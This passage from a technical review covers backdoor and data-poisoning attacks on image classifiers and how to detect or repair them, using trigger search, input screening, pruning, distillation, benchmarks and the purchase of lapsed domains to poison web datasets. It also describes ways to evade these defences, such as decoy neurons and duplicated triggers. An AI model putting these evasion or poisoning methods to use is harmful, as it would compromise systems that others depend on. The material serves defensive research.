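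Levine and Feizi's most striking guarantee is for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. A program first sorts the pictures into two clusters without using their labels. A vote among the labels then decides which cluster is which digit, so false labels have little influence. The method classifies 95.5% of pictures correctly, and each of those is guaranteed to stay correct even if 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (46%) are false.

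Later methods improve on this voting scheme. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each image to train several networks, following a fixed plan that still limits the image's influence. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every network chooses between the two leading classes, and reports the highest certified accuracy at the time.

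Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least $n$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If so, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its networks learn from as few examples as possible. Larger guarantees would then have to come mainly from networks that need less data.

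The newest work, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), instead calculates how many false labels it takes to change each individual network's answer. In the frog example, the attacker has to change ten votes. If each took three false labels, the attack would need 30, and the certificate would rise from nine to 29. With networks that resist false labels well, a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than many small ones, which should also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. However, the exact calculation works only for sufficiently wide networks and doesn't cover altered pictures.

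## Can a finished network be tested and repaired?

Someone who downloads a trained network, or receives one from a contractor, usually can't inspect the training set or change how the network was trained. They may have a few hundred or a few thousand clean images of their own, but accuracy on those images reveals little about a backdoor. They can still search the network for a trigger, screen the images submitted to it, or change its weights to disable the backdoor.

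### Searching for a suspiciously small change

A single fixed pattern usually has to cover a good part of each picture to make an unpoisoned network classify trucks, frogs and everything else as aeroplanes. If the network has a backdoor for "aeroplane", nine white pixels may be enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to test networks for backdoors.

Their program takes each class $y_t$ in turn and searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $k$ that send clean images to that class while covering as little of them as possible:

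$$\min_{m,k}\ \sum_{x\in X} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot k),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

This uses the same stamping formula as the BadNets attack. $X$ is a set of clean images, $f$ is the network, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, so a trigger that completely replaces nine pixels has a size of 9. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images. The search needs the network's weights, because each step follows the gradient of the loss.

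The result is one size $s_c$ for each class. To decide whether a class is abnormal, Wang and colleagues compare its size with the median, which one extreme value hardly moves:

$$\text{score}_c=\frac{|s_c-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{median}_j\,|s_j-\text{median}(s)|}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The test flags a class if its score is above 2 and its size is below the median.

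Here is an example with invented sizes for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

| Class | Size of smallest change (pixels) | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 14 | 66 |
| Car | 85 | 5 |
| Bird | 70 | 10 |
| Cat | 62 | 18 |
| Deer | 75 | 5 |
| Dog | 78 | 2 |
| Frog | 82 | 2 |
| Horse | 90 | 10 |
| Ship | 96 | 16 |
| Truck | 104 | 24 |

The median size is 80 and the median distance is 10, so the denominator is 14.8. "Aeroplane" scores 66/14.8, about 4.5, and the test flags it. "Cat", the next smallest, scores only 1.2.

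Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four with BadNets, poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data. The other two came from the Trojan attack, which retrains a finished network to respond to a trigger designed to activate particular neurons. The target class scored above 3 in all six, and no class scored above 2 in the unpoisoned versions. In the road-sign network, the attacker's trigger covered 16 pixels, and the search reconstructed a pattern of size 14.7 in the same place.

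In a backdoored network that recognises 1,283 people, the test also wrongly flagged 23 of them. False alarms are likely with this many classes. If the sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29 of 1,283, would fall below the threshold. Searching every class of the network took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that abandons unpromising classes early.

### Triggers that the search misses

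In the example above, the test flags only sizes below about 50 pixels. If the smallest change for "aeroplane" were 55 pixels, the class would score 1.7 and the network would pass. On GTSRB, the test missed white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. In the network with 1,283 faces, it detected triggers covering up to 39% of the picture, because clean classes there needed larger changes too.

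A pattern blended into a whole CIFAR-10 picture at 20% strength has a size of 0.2 × 1,024 pixels, or about 205, which is larger than the size for any class in the example. The test could still catch it if a small piece of the pattern were enough to activate the backdoor.

Image-specific triggers violate the assumption that one mask and one pattern work on every image. Hidden noise computed for one picture often fails on another. If no single noise pattern can meet the search's 99% requirement, the smallest change for the target class may be about the same size as those for the other classes.

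The test also relies on the median being typical of clean classes. On GTSRB, it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers, and on MNIST the limit was 3 of 10. The search still reconstructed the triggers, so a person who looked at them might have noticed the attack. If a trigger works only on certain source classes, the owner has to search each pair of source and target classes separately. For GTSRB, that means 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43.

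### Watching for answers that never change

An owner can also screen pictures as they arrive. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) overlays each incoming picture with clean ones and checks how the network responds. In the paper's example, a backdoor makes a digit network classify any digit with a white corner square as a 7. The network's answers vary when a clean 8 is blended in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but the answer is always 7 when the 8 carries the square.

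They measure this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for the $n$th of $N$ overlaid pictures, then

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}$$

$H$ is 0 if the network assigns all the probability to one class for every overlaid picture, 1 if it always splits the probability evenly between two classes, and 3.3 if it always splits it evenly between ten. A low value is suspicious. The owner needs the network's output probabilities but not its weights.

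The formula measures the uncertainty of each prediction, although the digit example is about differences between predictions. A network that confidently predicted a different digit for each overlay would also score 0. The method works because networks are usually uncertain about a mixture of two pictures, so it would raise more false alarms on a network that stays confident about mixtures.

To set the threshold, the owner calculates $H$ for clean pictures and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate. In one CIFAR-10 test, $H$ for clean pictures had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If $H$ follows a bell curve, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27.

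With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the detector caught all 2,000 triggered pictures in each of two tests on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB. On MNIST, it missed 1.85% of pictures with the white square, although the paper says that this setting always keeps the miss rate below 1%. When a small trigger was faded to a tenth of its strength, the detector still missed only 0.1% of the pictures at a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

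The overlay test also detected a Hello Kitty pattern that covered the whole picture, a kind of trigger that the search for small changes can miss. The margin was thin, though, as the lowest entropy among clean pictures was 0.0035 and the highest among triggered ones was 0.0024.

The method depends on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture. A trigger that works only on certain source classes also needs the features of those classes, which an overlay disturbs. Gao and colleagues built such a backdoor with seven source classes in CIFAR-10. They concluded that an owner would need some triggered pictures to detect it, and an owner in this position has none.

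### Covering suspicious regions

STRIP flags a picture but doesn't recover the right answer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, try to do both with a method named TRIM. It requires no clean images and uses only the class that the network returns:

1. A public segmentation program divides the picture into regions. TRIM ignores any region larger than a quarter of the picture, since it is probably the main object or the background.
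2. TRIM covers one region at a time, fills the gap with plausible content, and submits the result to the network. If the predicted class changes, it marks the region as suspicious.
3. It fills all the marked regions of the original picture and accepts the network's answer for this cleaned version.

TRIM also uses a separate network to compute a feature vector for each region it checks. It stores these vectors and reuses the earlier result when a similar region appears. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, only about 10% of regions needed to be filled in.

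The next table gives results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with 10% of the training set poisoned.

| Attack | Attack success, without / with TRIM | Clean accuracy, without / with TRIM |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.2 / 3.3 | 91.3 / 87.2 |
| Blended pattern | 100 / 6.1 | 91.0 / 87.9 |
| Correct labels (Turner and colleagues) | 99.0 / 1.2 | 92.0 / 82.5 |
| Two triggers | 91.6 / 3.5 | 89.7 / 84.1 |
| Input-aware (a different trigger for each image) | 98.1 / 16.3 | 90.6 / 86.0 |

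On ten ImageNet classes, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 78.5% without a defence to 5.1% with one. One of the five succeeded only 10.5% of the time even without a defence, which is about chance for ten classes. Excluding that attack, the average fell from 95.5% to 4.8%.

Clean accuracy falls because covering a small region, such as a bird's head, can also change the answer for a clean picture. In a test on ImageNet pictures, clean accuracy fell from 78.5% at the strictest setting to 38.2% at a looser one that let TRIM purify more regions. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose their size limit of a quarter partly by comparing attack success rates, which an owner without triggered pictures can't do.

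The tests also covered a narrower range of triggers than the table suggests. The main ones used triggers of 3 by 3 pixels, so the blended pattern was probably a small patch rather than a cartoon covering the whole picture. Such a cartoon would leave no separate region to remove. An attacker could also stamp the same trigger twice. If either copy is enough alone, covering one doesn't change the network's answer, so TRIM marks neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that triggers can hide each other in this way.

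Speed depends on the program that fills the gaps. The high-quality program, an image generator, took 5.9 seconds per filling on a fast graphics card, and a simple one took 0.02 seconds.

### Removing idle neurons

Screening leaves the backdoor in place, so an owner may prefer to repair the network. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) is based on the idea that a backdoor uses the network's spare capacity. In the earlier BadNets attack, some neurons responded to the trigger but stayed idle on clean images. Here, a "neuron" in a convolutional layer means one filter and its feature map.

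The owner runs clean images through the network, records the average response of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean images nor the trigger, so removing them has no effect. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so the attack starts to fail as they are removed. Eventually the owner reaches neurons needed to classify clean images, and stops pruning when accuracy drops. In the three attacks tested, the backdoor stopped working after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed.

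An attacker who controls the training can easily evade a defence that relies on pruning alone. The attacker prunes the network first, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then puts the removed neurons back as idle decoys. The owner's pruning removes only the decoys. In a face-recognition test, the attack did not begin to fail until pruning had reduced accuracy on clean images to below 23%.

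Liu and colleagues therefore add fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean images. Fine-tuning alone can fail against an ordinary backdoor because neurons that stay idle on clean images receive no gradient, so their weights don't change. It works better against the pruning-aware attack because that attack's backdoor shares its neurons with the normal task.

The table shows results for ordinary backdoors, with attack success first and clean accuracy second, in per cent. For the road-sign attack, any wrong answer counted as a success, so its success rate is the share of clean accuracy lost when the trigger is present.

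| Task | No repair | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, with sunglasses as trigger | 100 / 97.8 | 0 / 97.8 | 0 / 97.8 |
| Spoken digits | 77.0 / 99.0 | 43.5 / 99.0 | 2.0 / 98.8 |
| Road signs | 99.1 / 84.9 | 92.1 / 85.7 | 28.8 / 87.3 |

Against the pruning-aware attack, fine-pruning reduced success to 0% for faces and speech and to 36.6% for road signs.

### Imitating a partly cleaned copy

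Fine-pruning did much worse in the experiments in *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). The researchers suspect that their network had too few neurons in its last convolutional layer, so that the same neurons served both the backdoor and the normal task.

Their own method makes a copy of the suspect network and fine-tunes it on clean images. This copy, the teacher, is only partly cleaned. The original network, the student, then trains on the same clean images while also learning to imitate the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the picture a layer responds most strongly. If layer $l$ produces feature maps $F^l_1,\dots,F^l_C$, its attention map is

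$$A(F^l)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F^l_i|^2$$

Each position has its own sum. If two feature maps have the values 3 and 4 at a position, the attention map has the value 9 + 16 = 25 there. Squaring gives extra weight to strong responses, which a trigger often causes.

The student minimises its ordinary loss $L$ plus the differences between the two networks' attention maps:

$$L+\beta\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|}-\frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|}\right\|$$

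$T$ is the teacher and $S$ is the student. Dividing each map by its length means only the distribution of attention matters, not its overall strength.

It isn't obvious why this works, since the clean images contain no trigger and the teacher still has some of the backdoor. Li and colleagues argue that an attention map combines all the neurons in a layer, so imitating it can also adjust backdoor neurons that the ordinary loss barely affects. However, the map squares each neuron's response, and a response of exactly zero would still give no gradient, so the explanation holds only if backdoor neurons respond at least weakly to clean images.

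The tests covered six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB. Each repair used clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. These are the averages.

| Repair | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 83.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 67.0 | 80.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 37.4 | 80.6 |
| Attention distillation | 7.2 | 80.8 |

Attention distillation worked best against Barni and colleagues' wave attack, which then succeeded 2.5% of the time, and worst against the Trojan attack, which succeeded 19.6% of the time. The defence depends heavily on the amount of clean data. With 1% of the training set, or 500 images for CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 35.9% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points. With 20%, the attacks almost always failed.

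Li and colleagues used a different $\beta$ for each attack, but a network's owner doesn't know which attack to expect. The researchers suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. A $\beta$ of 50,000 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points.

How well fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on the procedure. In the *Neural Cleanse* experiments, one pass over clean images equal to 10% of the training set left the success rates of BadNets attacks on MNIST and GTSRB above 93%. Li and colleagues reduced the BadNets success rate to 17.2% with clean data equal to 5% of the training set, but they used ten passes, large initial steps, and random cropping, mirroring and blanking of the images.

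*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that attention distillation lets too many attacks succeed and lowers accuracy. Its method also trains the student network to imitate the relations between different attention maps. In the best cases reported, attack success was 94.85% lower and accuracy 3.23% higher than with the original method.

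### Tuning only the abnormal neurons

Pruning can remove neurons that the normal task needs, and ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights. Cheng, Huang and colleagues blame these effects for the loss of accuracy in earlier repairs (*Dynamic targeted recovery method for backdoor model purification*, *Journal of Computer Applications*, July 2026). Two of the researchers, Huang Rong and Jiang Xueqin, also worked on the coloured-edge and condensation attacks.

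The method first examines each neuron's pre-activation, the total it computes before the network sets negative values to zero. The pre-activation gives more information than the output does, because two neurons that both output zero can have very different totals. The program treats neurons whose pre-activations look abnormal as poisoned, then fine-tunes only those neurons.

During the repair, the program keeps monitoring the neurons' behaviour and updates the list, because tuning some neurons can change the inputs to others and the initial list may go out of date. Some neurons also keep looking abnormal although tuning them contributes little to the repair. Cheng and colleagues exclude these neurons from the list using a rule from tabu search, an optimisation technique that temporarily forbids unpromising moves.

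The table gives averages over four to six attacks per dataset.

| Dataset | Attack success, before / after repair (%) | Clean accuracy, before / after repair (%) | Neurons tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99.20 / 0.03 | 94.08 / 95.50 | 107 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.52 / 0.21 | 93.05 / 93.58 | 131 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.98 / 0.00 | 71.22 / 71.79 | 74 |

Clean accuracy rose by 0.10 to 2.84 points in every test, whereas fine-pruning and attention distillation usually lower it. On CIFAR-10, the earlier method of adversarial neuron pruning affected 322 neurons and left an average attack success of 1.87% and a clean accuracy of 90.40%. Such methods had already stopped most of the attacks, so much of the advantage over them is in accuracy.

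Cheng and colleagues also compare their method with anti-backdoor learning, which had a clean accuracy of only 78.12% on CIFAR-10. That comparison is less informative because anti-backdoor learning trains a new network on the poisoned set instead of repairing a finished one.

The number of neurons tuned matters for some attacks. Against the Trojan attack on CIFAR-10, tuning 38 neurons left an attack success rate of 14.67%, tuning 59 left 3.23%, and tuning 79 left 0.27%. Clean accuracy was between 93.2% and 93.4% in all three cases. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and can't tell from clean accuracy that too few neurons were tuned.

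The six attacks were BadNets, Trojan, WaNet, a blended pattern, a dynamic trigger, and Turner and colleagues' attack, which uses correctly labelled images. They didn't include either of the attacks Huang and Jiang had helped to design.

### What a repaired network may still hide

The researchers could calculate the success rates above because they had planted the triggers themselves. A network's owner has at best a reconstructed trigger, and a repair can stop the reconstructed trigger from working without stopping the attacker's original.

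Wang and colleagues used their reconstructed trigger to choose which neurons to prune from a face-recognition network with a Trojan backdoor. After they pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The two triggers activated partly different neurons. The original covered 3,481 pixels, and the reconstruction had a size of 311.

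A different repair worked better on the same network. The researchers stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of the images in a clean sample, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on the sample for one pass. The original trigger's success rate fell to 3.7%. Across all six networks, it fell to 6.7% or less. The researchers could confirm these results only because they had the original triggers.

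A network can also contain more than one backdoor. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same target class in a road-sign network, each a white square in a different position. One round of searching and repairing removed only one. After three rounds, each of the nine worked less than 5% of the time. An owner who doesn't know how many triggers there are can't be sure when to stop, and the search may miss large or image-specific triggers in every round.

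A repair may leave some backdoors dormant instead of removing them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cite work on reactivation attacks, in which small changes to the input restore a backdoor that seemed gone. A low success rate for the original trigger would not rule out a dormant backdoor.

Liu and colleagues say they have no strong guarantee against an attacker who prepares for fine-pruning. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and from some weights, further training on clean images may never remove the backdoor. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning could help. Enough noise would erase any backdoor, but it would also erase everything else the network had learned, so the owner would have to retrain it from scratch.

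## Do the attacks and defences hold up in independent tests and in practice?

Most of the figures so far come from the people who designed the attack or defence. Each team chose its own networks, images and training settings, so a high success rate may reflect either a good method or a favourable test. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that appeared at a conference in 2021, tested several clean-label attacks under the same conditions.

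### Attacks that depended on their set-up

The researchers first tested four attacks: feature collision, the polytope attack by Zhu and colleagues, the adversarial-noise backdoor by Turner and colleagues, and the hidden trigger by Saha and colleagues. For each, they rebuilt an original CIFAR-10 set-up and ran 100 trials with randomly chosen images and classes. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, the polytope attack in 88%, the adversarial-noise backdoor in 86% and the hidden trigger in 69%. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

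| Change | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| Usual optimiser and data augmentation | Feature collision fell to 51%, polytope to 19% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | Hidden trigger fell to 18% |
| Victim's design unknown to the attacker | Feature collision, polytope and hidden trigger all fell below 20% |
| Target image mirrored after the attacker made the poison | Feature collision fell to 7% |
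| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | All four attacks weakened |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | All except polytope weakened |

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The original tests of feature collision and the polytope attack used only networks pretrained with the optimiser Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the simpler optimiser that most engineers used for convolutional networks, were harder to poison.

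The pretraining result matters because three of the attacks assume the victim adapts an existing network to new data, but in the original experiments the supposedly new data overlapped with the pretraining data. The mirroring result matters in practice because an attacker who wants a camera system to misclassify a particular car can't know exactly what image it will capture.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set a standard test in which the classes are chosen at random and the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8. The attacker poisons either 25 of the 2,500 images used to retrain the network's last layer, or 500 images in the full CIFAR-10 training set. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

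| Attack | Last layer, known network | Last layer, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26.0 |
| Adversarial noise (Turner and colleagues) | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden trigger (Saha and colleagues) | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

An unpoisoned network with 93% accuracy gives any particular wrong answer for slightly less than 1% of images on average. Five of the six attacks therefore did little better than chance on networks trained from scratch. The pixel limit again handicapped Turner and colleagues' attack by making its patch faint.

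Gradient matching had a 26% success rate in the benchmark, compared with 90% in Geiping and colleagues' own test. The benchmark halved the limit on how much the attacker could change each pixel. It also averaged the results over three network designs, and the attacker had access to only one of them. The ranking of the attacks also depended on the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, with networks trained from scratch, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%, though each attack had only 25 trials.

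These figures describe attacks published up to 2020. Sleeper Agent (Souri et al., 2021) succeeded 37% of the time with the benchmark's 500 poisoned images and pixel limit of 8. Wu and colleagues later reached 96% with only two poisoned images, using a different kind of trigger. The benchmark's warning about fragile set-ups still applies, but its low success rates are out of date.

### Easy and hard targets

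An average success rate can also hide large differences between target images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, retested attacks from the benchmark. (This is not the team that hid a backdoor in false labels.) They used gradient matching to try to get 100 aeroplane pictures misclassified as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. Each attack poisoned 1% of the training set and was tested on eight trained networks. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 attacks succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. The attacker knew the victim network's design, which partly explains why the average is so far above the benchmark's 26%.

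To predict which images are vulnerable, the researchers train $M$ networks on clean data for $N$ passes each and count how often the networks classify the image $x_t$ correctly:

$$\text{score}(x_t)=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(m,n)\text{ for which }f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t}{M\times N}$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is network $m$ after pass $n$, and $y_t$ is the true class. With 100 networks and 40 passes, the score is the share of correct predictions out of 4,000. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 aeroplane images with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

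Part of that gap exists even without poisoning. Across all ten classes, the clean network already gave the attacker's answer for 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and false class, and the main comparison seems to count these as successes. The score also predicts vulnerability poorly for ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 no relation. On Tiny ImageNet, the score did not predict vulnerability consistently.

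Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report attack success on the hardest targets rather than an average over random ones. An owner who wants to protect particular images, such as those of one person, should instead look for the most vulnerable images.

### What defence papers test and leave out

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. All but two appeared between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences on AI or security. The reviewers added the other two, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because so many papers use them for comparison.

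More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. A typical paper used three datasets and between one and five attacks, most often BadNets and the blended pattern. The reviewers dated all five of the most popular attacks to 2021 or earlier. The papers rarely tested attacks in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

Many papers also omitted information that a network's owner would need. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, about 5% reported running time, and most did not discuss what the defence does to an unpoisoned network. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how well the attacks were hidden.

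About 58% of the papers in the review tested an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, although the review's introduction says that researchers almost never do this. The test matters because some defences that stop standard attacks fail against attackers who know them. *BackdoorBench* describes the field as an arms race in which new methods quickly break the assumptions of older ones.

### One team runs the defences side by side

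Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 of their own experiments on 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers). They tested four network designs and five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One of the attacks, Narcissus, keeps the poisoned images' correct labels. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

The next table shows CIFAR-100 results for five of the defences, as percentages averaged over attacks and network designs. The poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set.

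| Defence | Attack success at 0.5% / 1% / 5% / 20% poison | Clean accuracy at 0% / 5% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring along one direction (Tran and colleagues) | 41 / 64 / 80 / 95 | 69 / 55 |
| Attention distillation | 32 / 33 / 21 / 25 | 68 / 62 |
| PDB (acts during training) | 34 / 37 / 22 / 21 | 72 / 62 |
| Trap and Replace (acts during training) | 27 / 18 / 18 / 18 | 55 / 53 |
| Metasift (acts before training) | 8 / 23 / 48 / 68 | 13 / 12 |

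None of the five achieves both a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy. On MNIST, PDB had kept accuracy near 99% and attack success below 10%.

The defences' ranking reversed on ImageNet, so their results on small images would have been a poor basis for choosing one. Metasift, which ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100, was the only defence that worked, with attack success of at most 1% and clean accuracy of about 66% to 80%. The others failed to stop the attacks, ruined the network's accuracy or, like PDB, did not finish in time.

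Two features of the test make some defences look worse than they might be in use. First, an attacker who relabels 5% of CIFAR-100 moves about 2,500 images into a class that has only 500 clean ones. Tran and colleagues' method probably fails because the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones, which is also why SPECTRE failed in the SCR tests. Second, the researchers used the default settings in each defence's published code and acknowledge that tuning might have helped, although an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tune against it.

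The averages at different poisoning rates are also hard to compare. A correctly labelled attack can't poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, because its target class makes up only 1% of the images. The 5% and 20% columns therefore probably leave out Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks to stop. That omission may be why attention distillation and PDB seem to improve as the poisoning rate rises.

Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them, so a single run can be misleading. A separate test covered three methods that check trained networks, including Neural Cleanse. The methods detected successful BadNets attacks on several network designs but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

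The reviewers make eleven recommendations to address these gaps. Researchers should publish their code and test on small and large datasets, different families of networks, and old and new attacks. The tests should cover triggers hidden in different ways and attackers who know the defence. They should also include easy attacks, because one clustering defence that might have looked advanced let BadNets, an easy attack, succeed 94% of the time. Researchers should tune on several datasets, repeat each run, and report the spread of results, the running time and the effect on unpoisoned networks. The reviewers also want more defences that act before or during training, combinations of general and specialised methods, and a standard protocol so that teams don't have to rerun the same comparisons.

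The review does not cover journals, so its count leaves out the defences published in Chinese journals, such as Cheng and colleagues' repair of abnormal neurons and the staged defence by Xiao, Ding and Zhang.

### When more poison helps the defender

A group led from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, runs *BackdoorBench*, and an extended version of its paper appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in August 2025. It reports 11,492 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, network and poisoning rate. To compare defences, the developers use a score that rewards a fall in attack success, $\Delta_A$, and penalises a fall in clean accuracy, $\Delta_C$:

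$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_A)-\max(0,\Delta_C)+1}{2}$$

A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96. One that changes nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 0% but accuracy from 93% to 10% scores 0.585. Because a defence can score better than doing nothing while destroying most of the model's accuracy, rankings by this score need clean accuracy reported alongside.

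Most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. How well the attacks worked also depended on the network. VGG19 was especially vulnerable to BadNets but generally less vulnerable than the other networks to attacks using image-specific noise and warping.

Attacks usually succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose, even against defences that filter the training set, because the filters miss more poisoned images when there are more of them. But against fine-tuning, fine-pruning, attention distillation and Neural Cleanse, attack success first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply.

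The developers studied this reversal with Turner and colleagues' correctly labelled attack on CIFAR-10. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored network classified 99% of the clean images used for fine-tuning correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and barely changed the network. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. A simpler reason for the lower accuracy may be that, at 10%, the training set has no clean images of the target class left, which could by itself lower accuracy by seven points. The result may not extend to attacks with false labels.

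The results of anti-backdoor learning on this attack changed even more abruptly with the poisoning rate. The defence picks out 500 images whose loss is low early in training, expecting them to be poisoned. At a 5% poisoning rate, none of the 500 was poisoned, and at 10% all of them were. Li and colleagues had reported that their defence reduced attack success to 0% at both 1% and 10%, so their good result at 1% may depend on details of training.

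The benchmark results also included exceptions to the rule that networks learn poisoned images first. In some BadNets runs, the loss fell more slowly on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, although the backdoor worked well after training. The developers suspect that random cropping and other augmentation disrupted the small patch. A defence that looks for images the network learns early could miss such an attack.

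### Buying part of a dataset

All these experiments start with poison already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how it could get there. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions or labels, because storing and distributing the pictures would be costly or raise legal problems. Each user has to download the pictures from those addresses. If a website's registration has lapsed since the list was made, a new owner can serve different pictures from the old addresses, so the person training on the dataset sees different images from the person who checked it.

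The researchers measured how much of each dataset was hosted on lapsed domains that were for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. The share that $1,000 would have bought ranges, depending on the dataset, from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61% in the paper's table, but from 0.02% to 0.79% in its text. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

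To find out whether anyone still downloaded the pictures, the team bought a few of the websites, logged the requests and returned an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

These shares are small beside the poisoning rates in classifier experiments, which are most often 1% or 5% in defence papers and go no lower than 0.1% in *BackdoorBench*. But 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000 images, far more than the 500 in a typical CIFAR-10 attack, and the number of poisoned images may matter more than their share. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) draws that conclusion about documents for language models, based on the finding that 250 can be enough whatever the size of the model. The evidence is less clear for image classifiers. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and varied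 the size of the dataset, attack success followed no consistent trend.

The attacker must also control pictures with useful labels. On FaceScrub, a collection of about 100,000 face pictures, 0.61% is roughly 600 images, but they may be spread over many people. Chen and colleagues' speckle attack used only 115 images, all under one person's name. Unlike most clean-label attackers, however, this attacker can change a picture after the human check while its label stays fixed, so the checker need not have seen any mismatch between them.

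Carlini and colleagues simulated such an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the set) whose captions matched the false answer they wanted, keeping the captions. The attack changed the network's answer for a chosen image 60% of the time. That network was a transformer trained to match pictures with text, so the result doesn't give a success rate for a convolutional classifier.

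The main safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Maintainers publish a hash for each original picture, and the downloading program discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. After the team's warning, six datasets added hashes, and the most popular downloading program gained an option to check them. Three datasets released later still had none.

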